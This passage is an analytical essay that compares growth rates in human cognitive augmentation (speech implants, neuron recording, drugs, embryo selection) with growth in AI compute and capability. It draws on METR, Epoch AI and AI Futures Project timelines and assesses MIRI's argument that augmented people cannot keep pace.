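A supporter of the claim that augmentation can match AI's hardware advantages could reply that nobody has tried very hard. DARPA's billion dollars over 24 years comes to about $42 million a year. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is more than 17,000 times DARPA's yearly average.

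This comparison exaggerates the gap, because data centres earn money from customers while DARPA's grants pay for research. DARPA is also only one source of funding for neurotechnology. Neuralink, for example, raised $650 million from investors in June 2025. But even the BRAIN Initiative's $680 million in its best recent year was less than a thousandth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

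More money could pay for permanent electrodes, larger trials and the long process of getting a device approved, which is where the memory implant stopped. It would help less with finding people to test. Researchers tested the memory implants on people who already needed electrodes for epilepsy, and the number of these patients at any time is limited. A larger budget would not make it ethical to perform the same surgery on healthy volunteers to help them remember half a word more per list.

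## Are augmented people or AI systems improving faster?

Augmentation has had little funding and few suitable volunteers, but augmented people could still catch up if their abilities were now growing faster than AI's. Researchers have measured both rates of growth, although in units that are hard to compare.

### Growth rates

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power that companies use to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, to about 10,000 times what it was. Companies achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The chips themselves improve more slowly, with a dollar buying about 49% more performance each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines, reports that the performance of the leading ones grew about 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips and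 the performance of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year.

These are measures of hardware. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability by timing people on software tasks and finding the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR (2026) estimated that since 2024 time horizons have doubled every 89 days on a newer set of tasks and every 109 days on an older set, which is about 17-fold and 10-fold growth a year. METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, or 8-fold growth a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

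In human augmentation, the closest match to computing power is the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording looked at five decades of experiments and found that this number doubled about every seven years, or about 10% growth a year.

Speech implants have improved much faster. In 2021 an implant developed by David Moses and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco produced 15 words a minute from a 50-word vocabulary. Two years later Sean Metzger and colleagues in the same laboratory reached 78 words a minute. Speed has changed little since then, and Casey Harrell, who uses a speech implant, averages 56 words a minute, but accuracy has improved greatly. In 2023 a decoder built by Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford got 24% of words wrong with a 125,000-word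 vocabulary, while Harrell's newest decoder got 0.8% wrong in tests. The number of users is also growing quickly. Neuralink implanted its first device in January 2024 and had more than 30 participants by 2026.

Average intelligence has grown slowly and may no longer be growing. Pearce mentions a rise of about three IQ points a decade, which is called the Flynn effect. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. They found the same pattern among brothers, which suggests that environment caused both the rise and the fall. Better conditions might therefore restart the rise.

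| Measure | Source | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines** | | | |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | Epoch AI | Since 2020 | 5 times |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 times |
| AI chip performance per dollar | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 1.5 times |
| Length of software task completed half the time | METR, Newsroom America | Since 2024 for the faster estimates | 8 to 17 times |
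| **People** | | | |
| Neurons recorded at once | Stevenson and Kording | 1950s to about 2010 | 1.1 times |
| Speed of speech implants | Moses, Metzger and their colleagues | 2021 to 2023 | 2.3 times, with little change since |
| Accuracy of speech implants | Willett, Card and their colleagues | 2023 to 2026 | Errors fell about threefold each year, or thirtyfold in all |
| People with Neuralink implants | Neuralink | 2024 to 2026 | 3 to 4 times, starting from one person |
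| Average IQ score | Pearce | Twentieth century | 0.3 points, and may have stopped |

The fast human trends both measure how quickly patients are regaining a lost ability, and they have little room left before patients reach the level of a healthy person. An implant that reads attempted speech can't go much faster than speech itself, and Harrell's decoder has few errors left to remove.

### Ten more years at the same rates

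If the computing power used for training grew fivefold each year for another ten years, it would reach 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, times its present level. If the number of neurons recorded at once doubled every seven years, it would grow over the same period by a factor of 2^(10/7), or about 2.7. At that rate, a 1,000-electrode implant would be replaced by one with about 2,700 electrodes.

AI training can't keep scaling at its current rate for ten years. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $27.6 trillion in ten years, which is close to the yearly output of the United States.

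But computing power would still grow faster than the number of neurons recorded, even if spending stopped rising. If chips improved by 49% a year, the same money would buy 54 times as much performance after ten years, or 20 times the growth in neurons recorded.

Growth in AI may slow well before it reaches the limit set by the size of the economy. Epoch AI notes that longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense. On current trends, companies would reach that length around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips, but Epoch AI expects the top AI companies to take a much larger share of the world's AI chips within a few years, after which they could expand only about as fast as chip production. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about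 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023.

Progress in augmentation might speed up instead. Stevenson and Kording studied recordings made with electrodes, but other methods use light. In 2021 Alipasha Vaziri's group recorded up to about a million neurons at once in mice, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. That is far more neurons than the electrode trend predicts, but the method requires genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull, and it is too slow to detect individual firings.

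### Why the units don't match

Five times as much computing power does not make a model five times as able. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many test results, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while training compute kept multiplying. Recording more neurons doesn't raise ability in proportion either. The speech decoders improved far more than the electrodes did, mostly because of better software.

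Even on METR's measure, which uses human working time, equal proportional increases are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but if the estimates of human time were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

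AI's rate of improvement also depends on the task. Developers can train a model by trial and error on coding or mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is much harder when success is difficult to define or slow to appear. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, AI continued to improve exponentially on some abilities, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI systems were useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

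In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, a technology writer, compares such trends with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI published some of the underlying figures in November 2026. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

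Naam has good evidence that METR's chart overstates what AI can do without help in a real workplace. But AI's success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and no measure of ability in healthy people has risen nearly as fast.

### The delays on the human side

When an AI company finishes a better model, all its customers can start using it within days. A drug, an implant or a genetic change takes much longer to reach anyone.

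Drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first tests in people to approval, according to an analysis of 2011 to 2020 by BIO, an American biotechnology trade group. About 8% of the drugs that entered trials were approved. A drug for healthy people might take longer, because regulators weigh a drug's risks against the harm of the disease it treats, and healthy people have no disease to treat.

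Implants also require surgery, and their hardware is difficult to upgrade. In the weeks after Neuralink's first operation, most of the threads carrying the electrodes pulled out of the patient's brain. The company restored much of his cursor control by changing the software, but it could not put the threads back without another operation. BrainGate began human trials in 2004 and is still running them.

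Embryo selection takes longest. A child from an embryo selected in early 2027 would be born late that year and turn 20 in 2047. The child would have the few extra IQ points that the genetic scores of 2027 could provide, and better scores would help only children conceived later. In those 20 years, a company that trained models one at a time, for nine months each, could finish 26.

### How the outcome depends on AI forecasts

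Slow augmentation methods might still arrive in time if AI took decades to surpass people. Forecasters disagree about whether it will take that long, and some have changed their minds in the past few months.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when AI will automate its own development. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly.

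In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a more advanced milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At this milestone, a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. The group also estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

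Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of it came from using AI. Lifland and his co-authors estimated from these figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

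This relies heavily on a single investigation, and outsiders have to trust METR's judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Lifland and his co-authors published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should get shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

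*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute ran the survey in April and May, months before METR's report on Anthropic.

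The two groups were predicting different things. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than automating AI research. But the AI Futures group sees a substantial chance that AI will meet a standard at least as demanding before 2028, so the forecasts still differ by about two decades.

The table shows how far three augmentations would have progressed by each group's date, assuming that a present-day implant has 1,000 electrodes and that Stevenson and Kording's growth rate applies to electrodes as well as neurons.

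| Augmentation | In 2028 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug that enters human trials in 2027 | In early trials | Approved around 2037 if it works, with time for a successor |
| Electrodes in an implant | About 1,200 | About 11,000 |
| Embryo that parents choose in 2027 | A baby | A 22-year-old |

If the AI Futures group is right, almost no augmentation that isn't already in use will matter. The experts' date would give researchers time to develop several, but probably not the most ambitious ones. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests that linking parts of the brain to each other would need more than a million connections to greatly improve problem-solving. Getting from 1,000 to a million takes ten doublings, or 70 years on the old trend. Augmented people in 2050 would also have to match the AI available then, rather than today's.

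### The cyborg horse

MIRI flatly denies that augmented people can match AI, and its argument is about pace. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, compares augmented people to a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. Engineers could in principle build a cyborg horse that kept up with the fastest racing car, but they would not have managed it before or around the time they built the car, even with a head start of up to twenty years.

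AI developers are in a similar position to car designers, who could choose any materials and layout that worked. Brain-implant engineers are more like someone trying to improve a horse, who would have had to keep it alive and connect machinery to muscles and nerves that nobody understood well.

The analogy does not prove that machines always win, because it uses a race whose outcome we already know. Farmers still grow wheat and breed better varieties because nobody has found a cheaper way to make flour without a plant. Improving a living thing can be the better method when the artificial alternative is hard to build. The argument therefore depends on whether artificial intelligence is now advancing faster than human augmentation, and the growth rates support the claim that it is.

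People could also reply that they don't need to outpace AI if they can direct it. MIRI is concerned about AI that no longer needs people to direct it, and asks what good it would do for a person to control ten computers by thought if an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

MIRI nevertheless thinks that people should pursue augmentation. Smarter people might find a way to avoid the dangers of advanced AI even if they could never compete with it directly. They might solve a technical problem in AI safety, for example, or work out how governments could enforce a halt to AI research. MIRI wants such a halt and does not consider augmentation a substitute for it.

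The growth rates matter mainly for whether augmented people can keep up with AI, which is a separate question from whether they would be useful. A scientist who is somewhat better at spotting a flawed safety plan is useful even if an AI thinks faster than she does. But she can only help if she is an adult before anyone builds the AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a genetically enhanced baby has to grow up, but thinks people probably have enough time. He had "some decades" in mind.

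### Does AI speed up augmentation as much as AI research?

Pearce's best answer is that smarter AI will give people better tools for improving themselves, so the gap need not keep growing. AI already provides such tools in some areas. Better AI decoders produced most of the recent gains in speech implants, and AI has greatly reduced the work of mapping neurons.

AI can also speed up the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug to act on it, and said it had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. It still had to test the drug on people, and the 71-patient trial that gave the first evidence of a benefit was published several years later, in 2025.

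Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers need 5 years to find a drug and 10.5 years to test it and get it approved. An AI that found the drug instantly would cut the total from 15.5 years to 10.5, making the process about 1.5 times faster. Better candidates would also fail less often, which would save money and reduce the number of attempts, but each successful drug would still take 10.5 years.

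Based on METR's evidence, AI is already speeding up AI research by about 1.7 times, which is close to the 1.5 times in this example. But 1.5 is the most that faster discovery could achieve here, while the speedup from AI is probably still rising.

AI research can keep accelerating because its experiments run on computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that better software halves the computing power needed for a given result about every six months. At that rate, an experiment that takes four weeks would take one week on the same chips a year later. Forethought argues that once AI can do all the work of AI research, progress could keep accelerating without new hardware. The two obstacles it names are a fixed supply of chips, which limits how many experiments can run at once, and the months it can take to train a new model. Better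 software also shortens training, but it can't shorten the pregnancies that genetic enhancement of embryos requires.

The strongest reply on Pearce's side is that institutions cause many of the delays in medicine. In 2020 companies took Covid-19 vaccines from design to emergency authorisation in less than a year by overlapping the stages of testing and starting production early. If governments treated augmentation as equally urgent, a ten-year process might shrink to a few years. But the vaccine trials could count infections within months, whereas a trial of a drug that changes how the brain develops would need years to show whether it raised intelligence, and longer to rule out the kind of hidden drawback that Algernon's law predicts.

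Progress in augmentation can also help AI. MIRI worries that a partial understanding of how the brain represents knowledge would give AI researchers new ideas before biologists could finish an interface. Benson-Tilsen has a similar worry about brain emulation, where partial success might be a major advance in AI.

### What a slowdown would buy

Slowing AI down would also give augmentation more time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that Amodei then wrote a second essay on what AI legislation should include.

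Amodei wrote of gaining "an extra year or two". He wanted the time for making AI safer, and a year or two could be very valuable for that. It would do much less for augmentation:

- Two years on the old trend would raise the number of electrodes in an implant by about 22%.
- A drug that entered trials when the slowdown began would be about a fifth of the way to approval when it ended.
- An embryo that parents chose on the first day would be a one-year-old child.

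A slowdown would help a little more than these figures suggest, because biologists could keep using existing AI systems, and so Pearce's feedback loop would continue on the human side while AI progress slowed. A company with an implant already in a large trial might also finish the trial. But for a generation of genetically selected children to grow up before AI surpassed them, the slowdown would have to last ten to twenty times as long as the one Amodei described.
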